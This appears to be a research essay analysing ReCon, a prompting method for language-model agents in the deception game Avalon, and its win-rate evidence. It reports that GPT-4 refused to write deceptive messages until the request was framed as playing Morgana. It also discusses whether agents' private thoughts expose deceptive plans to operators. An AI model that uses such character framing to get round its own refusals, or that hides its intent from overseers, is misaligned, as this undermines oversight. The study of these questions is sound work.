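The second-order prompt, however, suits Merlin better than Morgana. It has the agent check whether its speech might "inadvertently reveal" something, but Morgana also needs to make Percival believe she is Merlin. The prompt does not cover that aim, so she has to get it from her role hint to impersonate Merlin and from the refinement prompt's instruction to pursue her side's goal.

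Safety training did not stop GPT-4 from writing deceptive messages as a character in Avalon. The model refused when Wang and colleagues asked it to write a message to deceive others, but complied when they told it that it was Morgana in Avalon and asked for a message that would deceive others into thinking she was Merlin.

### What the task prompts decide in advance

The task prompts also shape play, regardless of the second-order step's result. They instruct evil agents to get ideally one evil player onto each team and, once on a quest, to sabotage it by default, even if that risks exposure.

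Morgana's proposed team of three loyal players and herself fits these instructions exactly. An agent could leave out the Assassin just by following the task prompt, so the choice doesn't necessarily show clever perspective-taking.

The order of the steps also limits the effect of perspective-taking. The task prompt is left out of step 6, where the agent considers the other players' reactions, and included again in step 7, where it revises its answer. If the agent concludes in step 6 that sabotage would expose it, it then revises its answer given both that conclusion and the task prompt's instruction to accept the risk.

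No speech can fully undo the resulting evidence. Suppose an evil Player 1 goes on a quest with Player 2, then on another with Player 3 and a Loyal Servant, and both fail. The Servant is left with five possible evil pairs, four of which include Player 1. If each pair is equally likely, Player 1 has an 80% chance of being evil.

This makes it hard to test how well evil agents can hide. Under these instructions, an agent may be exposed because it sabotaged quests as told, rather than because it spoke carelessly. A win does not necessarily show good concealment either, since the evil side can win by sabotaging three quests even if the loyal players have identified an evil player by the end. Comparing agents with and without the second-order step is still fair if everything else is the same, but it shows only how much the step helps an agent told to risk exposure.

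Other researchers give evil agents more freedom. Rahimirad and colleagues also make sabotage the default, but allow an exception for "a compelling strategic reason". They tell evil agents to leave out a teammate whom the loyal side has identified, and sometimes to approve an all-loyal team to keep their cover. Ellawela tells evil players to choose success or failure "strategically". These prompts give evil agents more ways to hide, so results from tests that use them are not directly comparable with ReCon's.

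### The published game log

Wang and colleagues print the public record of a complete game. Player 1 is Morgana, Player 2 is Merlin, Player 3 is Percival, Player 5 is the Assassin, and Players 4 and 6 are Loyal Servants. The leader's vote does not appear in the log.

| Leader | Proposed team | Morgana's vote | Assassin's vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgana | 1, 3 | Leader | Against | Rejected |
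| Merlin | 3, 6 | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Percival | 3, 6 | Against | For | Approved |
| Player 4 | 2, 4, 6 | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Assassin | 2, 4, 6 | Against | Leader | Rejected |
| Player 6 | 3, 4, 6 | Against | Against | Approved |
| Morgana | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Leader | Against | Rejected |
| Merlin | 2, 3, 4, 6 | Against | For | Approved |

Morgana votes against all six teams without an evil player. This follows her instructions exactly and creates a pattern that any attentive player could notice, but nobody mentions it. The Assassin is less consistent, opposing both teams that include Morgana and proposing an all-loyal team. The Assassin also votes for the team that completes the first quest, and that team is approved by three votes to two. No evil player goes on a quest, so the log contains no evidence of how the agents handled the instruction to sabotage.

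The clearest leak comes during the discussion of Players 3, 4 and 6. The Assassin suggests changing the team but asks everyone to think before voting. It then says aloud that this will hide the evil side's role in the suggestion, "keeping me shielded from suspicion". This reads like private planning that ended up in the speech, which the second-order step should catch. The loyal agents also miss it, and in the next round Player 6 warns the others about Merlin instead.

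Several agents also speak for a team and then vote against it. Percival, for example, calls the team of Players 3 and 6 suitable, votes against it, and proposes the same team on the next turn. There are six clear cases among the 40 recorded votes, four by the four loyal players and two by the Assassin, who is one of two evil players. Both sides therefore average one case per player, so in this game voting against a team after supporting it was no sign of being evil. The Assassin might gain from the inconsistency, but the loyal players had no obvious reason for it. The agents vote in response to a separate prompt, and the condensed version has no instruction to check the vote against what they have just said.

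Merlin's last proposal is much better. He chooses himself and Players 3, 4 and 6, and says he is leaving out Players 1 and 5 because it makes sense to use people from successful quests. Merlin has not been on a quest either, but any untested loyal player could reasonably propose the three successful players plus themselves. The team succeeds, the Assassin names Percival as Merlin, and the loyal side wins.

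It is unclear whether the evil side was using ReCon, because neither version of the paper identifies either side's method in this game and the log contains no private thoughts or drafts. The evil side used chain-of-thought prompting in the tests of loyal ReCon agents, while both sides used ReCon in the tests of evil ReCon agents. The demonstrations on the Wang and colleagues project page show ReCon only in the loyal roles of Loyal Servant, Percival and Merlin. If the Assassin was using chain-of-thought prompting, its leak illustrates the problem ReCon was designed to solve, but if it was using ReCon, ReCon's check failed to catch an obvious leak.

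### Whether private thoughts reveal intent

Wang and colleagues argue that ReCon also helps the person running the agent, who can read its private thoughts and step in before a deception does harm. In one example, the Assassin is discussing a team of two loyal players. It says they are good choices but warns against rushing to conclusions. In private, it reasons that it needs to blend in, build trust and find Merlin, and should neither fully agree nor fully disagree. Someone who saw only the speech would probably miss this plan.

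Wang and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell whether such thoughts are genuine. Their evidence is that the thoughts fit the agents' interests, but ReCon's prompts weaken this evidence because they instruct agents to produce thoughts that fit their roles. The role hints specify what evil agents should hide and whom they should fool, and the refinement prompt instructs the model to check that its thoughts align with its role.

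The example is also an easy case, because the operator assigned the Assassin its deceptive goal. The operator already knew that the agent would try to deceive and learns only how it plans to do so, which is still useful. Revealing a goal that nobody assigned would be a harder test.

Checking whether an agent's private text predicts its actions is more informative. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three frontier models in six repeated games, recording each agent's private plan, public announcement and final action separately. When agents broke their announced commitments, they had usually already written in the private plan that they would, more than 90% of the time in the conditions with the most deception. This supports treating private plans as a warning, at least in simple games where a program can compare the announcement with the action. Avalon speeches are harder to check because they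 often mislead through emphasis or omission, without promising anything.

*Four Bridges* (2026) takes a more cautious approach in a game where one agent knows which room is deadly. In one run, Claude Opus 5 proposed that each of the four players take a different room, and assigned another player to the deadly one. It acknowledged in its private thought that whoever went there would die, "but that's not my problem". The study classified this run as deceptive without using the private thought, which it printed only as an illustration. An Avalon researcher could also classify deception without using private thoughts, since the roles, speeches and votes are all on record.

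Researchers could also test directly whether an agent's private thoughts affect what it says. ReCon uses the private thought as input when drafting speech, so researchers could replace the thought and see whether the speech changes. If it rarely did, the operator would have little reason to trust the thought as an explanation of the speech.

Operators should also keep the drafts. If Merlin's first draft names Player 3 as Morgana and the final version does not, comparing them shows what the agent removed, even if its stated reason is unreliable. To prevent harm rather than explain it afterwards, the operator would have to read this material between steps 7 and 8, but the published algorithm adds the revised speech to the log immediately.

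## Deciding how many levels of belief to ask for

ReCon has the agent consider how the other players will see it when it speaks, but goes no further. A builder could add a level by having the agent also ask whether those players expect it to be putting on an act. In Avalon, this would matter most when the Assassin tries to name Merlin.

### A loyal player posing as Merlin

A Loyal Servant can imitate Merlin by steering team choices with more confidence than the public record justifies. If the Assassin is fooled and names the Servant at the end, the loyal side wins. Two levels of belief are enough to try this. In ReCon's second-order step, the Servant already predicts how the Assassin will hear a speech, so the Servant only needs the goal of being mistaken for Merlin.

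The further level matters when the Assassin allows for decoys, Servants who pretend to be Merlin. He asks what the Servant wanted him to conclude, decides that the real Merlin would never be so obvious, and looks for someone quieter. A Servant who foresees this must consider whether the Assassin will suspect an act, and may do best to seem hesitant, like a Merlin who is trying to hide.

If a player poses as Merlin and the Assassin isn't fooled, Merlin is in more danger than if no one had posed, because the Assassin has three candidates left instead of four. If the Assassin would otherwise guess at random, the pose helps only when the chance of fooling him is above one in four.

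Posing as Merlin is also hard because the Assassin knows who is evil. A Servant who accuses two players at random early on will usually be wrong, and a confident false accusation suggests that the speaker isn't Merlin. Later, the quest results may reveal the evil pair, but by then any player could accuse them, so a correct accusation no longer suggests secret knowledge. Percival can pose as Merlin more easily, by working out who Merlin is and echoing Merlin's hints early. Wang and colleagues print a game log in which the Assassin names Percival as Merlin, though nothing in it shows that Percival was trying to draw the guess.

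An Assassin agent may not consider decoys unless its prompts raise the possibility. *InMind* (2025), which uses the same six roles, describes an Assassin who tracks likely Merlins throughout the game. Ellawela's prompts leave the question of who Merlin is to the end, when the evil agents discuss the good players' "behavior and statements" and then choose a name. These prompts do not mention that a good player might be bluffing. ReCon's thinking prompt tells the agent to consider whether others are deceiving it, but only in general terms.

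There seems to be no published test of this extra level in Avalon, so the case for using it there rests on reasoning about the game.

### Reasons to stop early

Each level builds on an uncertain answer to the one before. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each level right, given that the earlier ones are right, it gets all three right only 51% of the time. A mistake at the highest level can also spoil a good speech. For example, Merlin might plan to cite a failed quest as grounds for suspicion, then decide to speak boldly instead because he thinks the Assassin expects Merlin to hide behind public evidence. If the Assassin actually takes speeches at face value, the bold speech reveals Merlin's identity.

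Opponents may not reason beyond the second order. Saad and colleagues cite behavioral models in which people mostly reason at the first or second order. In their version of Avalon, which has no Merlin, the agent asks the second-order question only about players it strongly suspects.

Saad and colleagues also compared ReCon-style reasoning with ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions and observations. A judge model preferred the ReCon version in 63.9% of pairs, although ReAct scored slightly higher on the checklist of criteria (3.9 against 3.8 out of 4). Two people who reviewed 100 of the pairs without knowing the players' roles almost always agreed with the judge. But both methods had to produce the same second-order beliefs about strong suspects, so the result is little help in deciding how many levels to use.

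The right number of levels of belief also depends on what the agent has to hide. GRAIL, which has no role to hide, uses only first-order reasoning. Rahimirad and colleagues argue that playing Merlin well would require second-order reasoning, which they plan to add.

The other tests of depth described below come from outside Avalon.

### Where ReCon's gain arose on BigToM

Wang and colleagues also tested ReCon on BigToM, a set of short stories with questions about what a character believes or will do. Each question has a right answer. In one story, Noor believes a pitcher contains oat milk, but a coworker has replaced it with almond milk. The models were the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of LLaMA-2, released in 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

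| Average score on BigToM | LLaMA-7b | LLaMA-13b |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | .52 | .73 |
| Chain-of-thought | .68 | .74 |
| ReCon after its first stage | .69 | .73 |
| ReCon after its second stage | .74 | .84 |

The final 7b figure is slightly doubtful. The six scores it is based on average .75, or .77 if one of them is replaced with its value in a second table.

Nearly all the gain over chain-of-thought prompting came from the second stage. With the larger model, this stage added 11 to 17 points on questions about what a character would believe or do given what the character had seen, but only 4 to 7 points on questions that required inferring a belief from an action.

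This does not show that asking about a deeper level of belief caused the improvement. The BigToM questions concern one character's belief, and the model has no listeners to deceive or inform. The second stage also lets the model check its answer again, which could help by itself. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues would have needed to test a version that only told the model to reconsider.

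### Staying one step ahead of the opponent

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Reasoning*, varied depth more directly, using GPT-4. Their method predicts the other players' moves recursively:

1. At K=1, the model chooses a move from the current situation and the history of play.
2. At K=2, it predicts each opponent's move in a separate call, treating that opponent as a K=1 player, and then chooses its best reply.
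3. At K=3, it treats each opponent as a K=2 player, who is in turn predicting everyone else's moves.

K=3 is therefore the first level at which the agent considers what others expect of it. Despite its number, it is closer to ReCon's second-order step than to the third level that a decoy might need.

In one test game, five players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and the number closest to 0.8 times the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should choose 40, and a player who expects the others to choose 40 should choose 32. In the first round, GPT-4 chose 47.3 on average with a direct prompt, 38.4 at K=2 and 32.8 at K=3, so the extra levels lowered its choices as intended. The other game was an auction in which players bid for water to survive a ten-day drought.

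| Opponents | Result for the tested player | Direct prompt | K=2 | K=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Guessing rounds won | 43% | 82% | 77% |
| Direct prompt | Auction rounds survived | 5.9 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| K=2 | Guessing rounds won | 4% | 52% | 60% |
| K=2 | Auction rounds survived | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.3 |

The third level did not help against opponents with a direct prompt, but it appeared to help against opponents at K=2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent should think one level deeper than its opponents. Each figure in the guessing results comes from 100 rounds, so chance could explain the small differences between K=2 and K=3. The large gain from K=1 to K=2 is clearer.

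Zhang and colleagues also tried K=4, but only in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents with a higher K betrayed more often, but betrayal is the better choice in that game whatever the other player does, so a player can choose correctly without predicting anyone.

Separate calls seem to matter as well as depth. When a single prompt told the model to predict the opponents' moves before choosing, it won 40% of guessing rounds on average across all opponents, compared with 65% for K=2. But with six players and no reuse of answers, one decision takes 6 calls at K=2, 31 at K=3 and 156 at K=4. Simulating a player is also difficult in Avalon because the model needs that player's private information. A Loyal Servant doesn't know who the Assassin or the Assassin's partner is, and would have to guess both.

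Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found that badly paired depths of reasoning can also ruin cooperation. In one game, two agents repeatedly chose A or B and scored only when their choices differed. Pairs whose orders differed by one scored the maximum of 75 points. Two order-1 agents scored zero because each stayed put, expecting the other to switch. An order-0 agent paired with an order-2 agent also scored zero when agents could see only their partner's last move.

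Their adaptive agent estimates its partner's order by imagining three partners, at orders 0, 1 and 2, and checking which best predicts the real partner's moves. It scored about 70 to 75 points with partners of fixed depth. This method would be hard to use within a single game of Avalon, because the Assassin names Merlin only once, at the end. Over a series of games against the same opponent, an agent could learn whether that Assassin tends to fall for decoys.

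Mu and colleagues also found that depth mattered less when each move had more than one good reply and the model's choices were more random. An Avalon speech usually has many acceptable versions, so a mismatch in depth may do less harm in Avalon than in the A-or-B game.

Results from two other benchmarks support starting with few levels of belief. In *TMGBench* (2024), second-order prompts for strategic games generally improved results no more than first-order prompts did, and Llama 3.1 70B did poorly with them. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) used a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Models were better at interpreting a hint than at predicting how another player would interpret one, and the first skill was more closely correlated with game scores (0.76 against 0.58). This doesn't prove that interpreting hints matters more, since a generally stronger model would tend to do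 well at both skills and at the game.

### Questions that really need several levels

Language models seemed able to handle much deeper nesting of beliefs in 2024, when *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues) reported that GPT-4 outperformed adults on sixth-order questions. HOPTOM, an October 2026 benchmark (You and colleagues), was built to separate real nesting from wording that overstates it.

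Their method counts the events needed to determine each layer of belief. One example question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. If Amy and Ben watched the last move together, that one event determines both Amy's own belief and her belief about Ben's, so the question has an effective order of one. If Amy secretly saw a later move while Ben was away, the later move determines her own belief and the earlier one determines what she thinks Ben believes, so the effective order is two.

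According to You et al., only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, needed four separate events. In the test that Street et al. used, questions at the highest level averaged an effective order of 2.0, partly because the published levels also counted the person answering.

The same shortcut works in Avalon for any question about a quest result, because all the players see the result together. Answering such questions correctly therefore doesn't show that an agent can handle a decoy.

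HOPTOM has 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event, with 200 at each order from one to five. The first row of the table averages four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, over all 1,000. The other rows cover only the 500 questions based on narratives, not those based on dialogues, so they are not directly comparable with the first.

| Mean accuracy | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
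|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Chain-of-thought | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| HOPTRACE | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

The direct answers roughly fit the idea that errors build up with each layer. If each layer independently had a 73.5% chance of being right, accuracy would fall to 54%, 40%, 29% and 21% at the second to fifth orders. But the errors were not random. In two smaller models that You and colleagues studied closely, half or more of the wrong fourth-order answers gave the answer to a shallower question. An Avalon agent that fails this way might report what Percival believes when asked what the Assassin thinks Percival believes.

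People struggled too. They scored about 9% on the fourth- and fifth-order questions combined, though they could not reread the stories.

HOPTRACE, the remedy proposed by You and colleagues, has the model read the story once and record who learned what and who knew that they had learned it. A program then searches these records separately for each layer of the question. HOPTRACE beat the best of the other prompting methods by 22.0 percentage points at fourth order and 38.5 at fifth. At second order, the level ReCon uses, it did no better than the best alternative.

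The case against asking about deeper levels of belief is weaker for models that reason at length before answering. With extended thinking turned on, accuracy on fourth-order questions was 60.5% for direct answers and 83.2% with HOPTRACE. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* attributes such gains to models finding the right answer more reliably, rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

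HOPTRACE would not transfer easily to Avalon. It tracks definite beliefs that come from seeing or hearing something, and You and colleagues leave uncertainty and indirect clues to future work. After the night phase, Avalon players see nearly all the same events but draw different inferences from them. A record of who witnessed what would be accurate but would not show whether the Assassin finds a speech suspicious.

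### Belief prompts and keeping secrets

Merlin's problem has a closer parallel in office work, where an agent must share some information and keep other information private. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this in 160 workplace scenarios, each with three to five agents. In one, a human resources agent helps to plan layoffs but must not reveal that an employee is on protected leave.

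The belief prompt has the agent keep a running record of what each other agent knows, wants and thinks about the agent itself. The record combines first-order and second-order questions, so the test can't show which level helped. A second method, the coach, analyzes the other agents afresh each turn. The privacy prompt has the agent check its message for leaks without modeling anyone else. Critical privacy violations include revealing restricted facts in public or to an agent who must not learn them.

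| Critical privacy violations | Basic prompt | Privacy prompt | Coach | Belief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3% | 17.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 | 8.1% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The abstract says GPT-4o's violations fell from 9.9% to 2.7%, but the detailed results start from 9.2%. YS and colleagues also tested a control prompt with the same structure and length, in which GPT-4o kept notes on its own plans instead of other agents' beliefs. Violations fell only to 7.1%, so most of the improvement seems to come from modeling the others. When the agent modeled others' beliefs, its score for sharing the right information also rose, from 0.44 to 0.54, so it didn't avoid violations by staying quiet. An agent playing Merlin also needs to share the right information while avoiding violations.

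The benefit did not extend to GPT-5, where the privacy prompt halved violations while the belief prompt barely changed them. The task is also easier than Merlin's in one respect, because each agent has an explicit list of facts to protect, whereas Merlin can reveal his role through a pattern of good advice without saying anything forbidden.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested belief prompts on 14 models in a game where two players must choose the same word without communicating. Each player has a profession, which the other may or may not know. Prompting models to think about the other player's knowledge improved coordination only for the most capable ones. Weaker models often followed the instruction but reasoned incoherently, for example by assuming that the other player shared their knowledge, and a Merlin agent could make the same mistakes.

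Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, struggled without the belief prompt when neither player knew the other's profession. When at least one profession was known, it did almost perfectly with any prompt. A belief prompt may therefore help a strong model most when the listener lacks information that the speaker has.

### A rule for choosing depth

Every Avalon agent should use the first-order step, and any agent with something to hide should also use the second-order step. Only a Loyal Servant with no idea who Merlin is can skip the second-order step. Avalon agents won less often when Wang and colleagues removed either step. Outside Avalon, the GPT-4o control in *SOTOPIA-TOM* suggests that modeling listeners can reduce leaks, but the GPT-5 result is a reason to compare listener modeling with a plain check for leaks.

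A third level is worth trying when the Assassin chooses whom to name and when a loyal player considers posing as Merlin. The Assassin's prompt could include the question "Which player might want me to think they are Merlin?", and the loyal player's could include "Would the Assassin suspect that I am posing?" Neither question is worth asking routinely, and the loyal player should ask the second only if there is evidence that this Assassin looks for decoys. The advice to stay one level ahead comes from number games, auctions and cooperative tasks, and still needs testing in Avalon.

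A builder can check whether the model can handle the extra level of belief, because test games record every agent's private thoughts. Before the Assassin's final guess, the loyal agent predicts whether the Assassin thinks it is Merlin, suspects it is pretending to be Merlin, or has ruled it out. The builder then compares this prediction with the Assassin's recorded reasoning and actual choice. If the agent's predictions are no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, the builder should remove the extra question.

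## Comparing win rates with and without the prompts

The simplest test of ReCon is whether agents that use it win more games. Wang and colleagues had teams of agents play complete six-player games, first with the whole method and then with parts of it left out. They used models from 2023, so the gains may differ with current ones.

### The match-ups and the models

Loyal ReCon agents played against evil agents that used chain-of-thought prompting, while evil ReCon agents played against loyal agents that also used ReCon. Wang and colleagues gave evil ReCon agents this harder opponent because online game statistics show that evil players have an advantage in Avalon. Chain-of-thought evil players already won 85.0% of their games against chain-of-thought loyal players. In a sample of 20 games, even winning all 20 would not have been significantly better than winning 17.

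ReCon builds on chain-of-thought prompting, so the comparison measures what its additional steps contribute. The 2024 version of the paper adds two baselines, a plain prompt and Tree-of-Thoughts, in which the model generates several lines of reasoning and keeps the best.

The ChatGPT games used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the Claude games used Claude 2. Wang and colleagues also tried LLaMA-2, but its 70-billion-parameter chat version consistently failed to answer in the required format. ChatGPT and Claude followed the format more than 90% of the time.

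### Results for the loyal side

ReCon raised the loyal side's win rate with both models:

| Loyal side's model | Method | Win rate | Likely record | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chain-of-thought | 15.0% | 3 of 20 | 5–36% |
| ChatGPT | ReCon | 83.3% | 15 of 18 | 61–94% |
| Claude 2, about 20 games | Chain-of-thought | 47.4% | 9 of 19 | 27–68% |
| Claude 2, about 20 games | ReCon | 78.9% | 15 of 19 | 57–91% |
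| Claude 2, about 40 games | Chain-of-thought | 45.0% | 18 of 40 | 31–60% |
| Claude 2, about 40 games | ReCon | 73.7% | 28 of 38 | 58–85% |

The win rates come from Wang and colleagues, but the records and intervals are estimates. The paper gives approximate numbers of games for Claude but no exact counts. For a total of about 20 games, only 9 wins out of 19 gives 47.4%, and similar reasoning suggests the other records. These records also nearly reproduce the paper's p-values. Each interval, calculated by Wilson's method, is the range of true win rates that fit the record reasonably well.

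Chance cannot plausibly explain the ChatGPT result, a gap of 68 percentage points with an interval of roughly 37 to 83. For Claude 2, the gap is 32 points in the smaller sample and 29 in the larger one, where the interval runs from about 7 to 47. ReCon therefore probably helped, but the benefit could have been small or very large.

The larger Claude sample seems to include the smaller one. Subtracting the earlier games leaves 13 wins out of 19 for ReCon and 9 out of 21 for chain-of-thought, or 68% against 43%. This is useful support because the first batch only just reached statistical significance, though the new games would not have reached it by themselves.

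The 15.0% baseline is low but not unusual for ChatGPT at the time, since it also did badly on the loyal side in *AvalonBench*. Claude 2 did much better with the same chain-of-thought method. Its opponents could partly explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues do not specify which model played the evil side in the Claude games.

The total number of games also likely varies between 17 and 20, without explanation. If some games ended early because an agent gave an unreadable answer, leaving them out could have favored one method.

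Wang and colleagues ran a further test because ReCon agents spoke much more formally than human players. When they prompted the agents to speak more like people, the win rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8%. When they also prompted for human-like thoughts, it fell to 70.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a human-like style can hurt performance, but the first drop probably amounts to one game, from 15 wins out of 18 to 14. The 70.0% is probably 14 wins out of 20, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 83.3% and 70.0% about one time in three. These results are too weak to justify rejecting natural speech for an agent that will play with people.

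### Results with ReCon on either side or both

The ChatGPT games fill three of the four possible combinations. The table gives the loyal side's win rate in each:

| | Evil side uses chain-of-thought | Evil side uses ReCon |
|---|---|---|
| **Loyal side uses chain-of-thought** | 15.0% | No games |
| **Loyal side uses ReCon** | 83.3% | 29.4% (printed as 19.4%) |

Wang and colleagues report win rates of 19.4% for the loyal side and 70.6% for the evil side when both sides use ReCon. The two rates add up to 90.0%, although every completed game has a winner. The 2023 version of the paper has the same figures.

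The loyal side's win rate was probably meant to be 29.4%, which differs from the printed 19.4% by one digit and makes the two sides' rates sum to 100%. A record of 12 evil wins and 5 loyal wins in 17 games would give 70.6% and 29.4%. A win rate of 19.4% would require at least 31 games, many more than the other ChatGPT tests seem to have used. Unfinished games probably don't explain the missing 10%, because no total below 100 games can produce both 70.6% and 19.4%.

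The mistake could instead be in the evil side's figure, which would then be 80.6%. But that percentage would also require at least 31 games, and it would imply a much smaller p-value than the one in the paper.

The bottom row shows that, against loyal players using ReCon, the evil side's win rate rose from 16.7% with chain-of-thought to 70.6% with ReCon. ReCon's 83.3% win rate on the loyal side therefore depended heavily on facing weaker opponents.

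Without a result for chain-of-thought loyal players against ReCon evil players, ReCon's benefit to the loyal side is known only against chain-of-thought opponents. This gap matters for anyone building a loyal agent that will face skilled deceivers. ReCon loyal players won 29.4% of games against ReCon evil players, which would be a substantial improvement if chain-of-thought loyal players would have won 5%, but almost none if they would have won 25%. Wang and colleagues instead compare games where both sides used chain-of-thought with games where both used ReCon, and argue that the method helps the loyal side more.

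### Leaving out one part at a time

Wang and colleagues also tested four reduced versions of ReCon:

- **Without the first-order step**, the agent thinks and drafts a speech without first guessing the other players' roles.
- **Without the second-order step**, it still revises its draft, but doesn't first consider how the other players will hear it.
- **Without refinement contemplation**, it gives its first draft as its speech.
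- **Without formulation contemplation**, it loses the first stage, including the role guess, but keeps the second.

Barnard's test, which is designed for small tables of wins and losses, was used to compare each version with chain-of-thought prompting. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

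| p-value against chain-of-thought | ChatGPT, loyal side | Claude 2, loyal side | ChatGPT, evil side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReCon | 0.000035 | 0.0484 | 0.0016 |
| Without first-order step | 0.0321 | 0.6497 | 0.0114 |
| Without second-order step | 0.0427 | 0.3427 | 0.0074 |
| Without refinement contemplation | 0.0183 | 0.0830 | 0.5484 |
| Without formulation contemplation | 0.0005 | 0.5324 | 0.0074 |

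Full ReCon did significantly better than chain-of-thought in all three settings. With Claude, none of the reduced versions differed significantly from chain-of-thought. On the evil side, only the version without refinement did not differ significantly from it.

The p-values also give rough estimates of the win rates, if we assume about 20 games for each version. These estimates are marked "about" in the next table. The bar chart in the paper is the better source for exact values.

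| Win rate | ChatGPT, loyal side | Claude 2, loyal side, about 20 games | Claude 2, loyal side, about 40 games | ChatGPT, evil side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReCon | 83.3% | 78.9% | 73.7% | 70.6% |
| Without first-order step | about 47% | 55.0% | 52.6% | about 58% |
| Without second-order step | about 45% | 63.2% | 60.0% | about 60% |
| Without refinement contemplation | about 50% | 75.0% | 63.9% | about 25% |
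| Without formulation contemplation | about 70% | 57.9% | 57.9% | about 60% |
| Chain-of-thought | 15.0% | 47.4% | 45.0% | 16.7% |

The estimate of 25% is the least certain, because a win rate of about 10% would fit the same p-value.

Wang and colleagues conclude that every part of ReCon helps in every setting. The full method did have the highest win rate each time, but their tests compare reduced versions with chain-of-thought, which only shows whether the remaining parts are useful. Testing whether the missing part matters requires comparing the reduced version with full ReCon.

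For ChatGPT on the loyal side, both perspective-taking steps seem to matter. Removing either one lowers the estimated win rate by more than 35 percentage points, a drop that chance would produce only about one or two times in a hundred. The Claude results are in the same direction but much weaker. In the larger sample, removing the first-order step lowers the win rate by 21 points (p of about 0.06) and removing the second-order step lowers it by 14 (p of about 0.2). With Claude, none of the four reduced versions differs significantly from full ReCon.

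The parts may still have helped with Claude. In the smaller sample, a version with 19 games had to win at least 15 to differ significantly from chain-of-thought, so most moderate improvements would not have reached significance.

The number of comparisons causes the opposite problem, because with 15 tests, chance alone can easily produce a p-value just below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.003, and only three results meet it: full ReCon with ChatGPT on each side, and ReCon without formulation on the loyal side. The Claude result for full ReCon does not, although the larger sample lowers its p-value to about 0.01.

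Oddly, with ChatGPT, leaving out the entire first stage seems to have lowered the loyal side's win rate less than leaving out only the role guess, which is part of that stage. Perhaps a first draft written without a role guess misled the later steps. Claude's results show the same pattern more weakly, but with both models the difference is small enough to be chance. The ablations are too noisy to rank the parts by importance.

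### How much of the gain came from GPT-4

The ChatGPT comparison has a serious flaw. The ReCon agents used GPT-3.5 for their first thoughts and drafts and GPT-4 to revise them, while the chain-of-thought agents used only GPT-3.5. ReCon's loyal players therefore had help from a stronger model, which the baseline team lacked and the evil players facing ReCon apparently lacked too.

Wang and colleagues recognized this problem and tested chain-of-thought prompting entirely on GPT-4. That version won 40.0% of its games, probably 8 out of 20. Changing the model therefore accounts for 25 of the 68 points between the original baseline and ReCon, leaving 43 that it does not explain. Chance would rarely produce a 43-point gap in samples of this size, but the interval around that gap is wide, roughly 12 to 64 points.

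This is a fairly demanding control, because the baseline used GPT-4 for everything while ReCon wrote its drafts with GPT-3.5. But it does not show how well ReCon would work without GPT-4. The second stage may need a strong model to predict how other players will interpret a speech, so a builder with only GPT-3.5 might see a much smaller gain. Running ReCon entirely on GPT-3.5 would have settled this.

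In one ablation, ReCon runs without refinement contemplation, so GPT-4 has no revisions to make. On GPT-3.5, this version won roughly half its games, compared with 15% for chain-of-thought (p = 0.0183). Wang and colleagues do not specify which model made the role guesses. If it was GPT-3.5, this version never used GPT-4, which would make it the fairest ChatGPT test of the first stage.

The loyal side's gain also seems to have depended on GPT-4 analyzing its listeners before revising its speeches. The version without this second-order step still revised its speeches but won only about 45% of its games, no more than the version that did not revise at all.

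On the evil side, the three reduced versions that kept GPT-4's revisions all did significantly better than chain-of-thought, and the one without revisions did not. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that refinement matters more for evil players. But GPT-4 being a stronger model would produce the same pattern, and they report no GPT-4 chain-of-thought test for that side. Leaving out the second-order step made little difference for evil players, which is plausible because that prompt suits Merlin better than Morgana.

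Claude's gain of about 29 points in the larger sample is a better estimate of the prompts' effect than ChatGPT's gain of 68 points, because both methods apparently ran on Claude 2 throughout. Wang and colleagues name only one Claude model and describe no division of work between models. Claude's gain is smaller partly because Claude started from a higher baseline and had less room to improve.

### Whether extra computation explains the gain

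ReCon agents answer four prompts for each speech, while a chain-of-thought agent using the same model answers only one. The improvement could come from the additional text and the chance to correct mistakes, whatever the prompts ask about.

Tree-of-Thoughts is a partial check on this explanation, because it also uses extra computation for each answer. For the BigToM story questions, Wang and colleagues had the model generate five plans and evaluate each five times, at both levels of a two-level tree. This takes far more model output than ReCon's four prompts, yet Tree-of-Thoughts averaged .66 with the smaller LLaMA-2 model and .72 with the larger one, slightly below chain-of-thought and well below ReCon.

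Wang and colleagues report that ReCon also beat Tree-of-Thoughts in Avalon, and that reduced versions of ReCon generally did too. They describe Tree-of-Thoughts' settings for BigToM but not for Avalon, and their significance tests cover only the comparisons with chain-of-thought. If the ChatGPT version of Tree-of-Thoughts ran on GPT-3.5, it had the same disadvantage as the main baseline.

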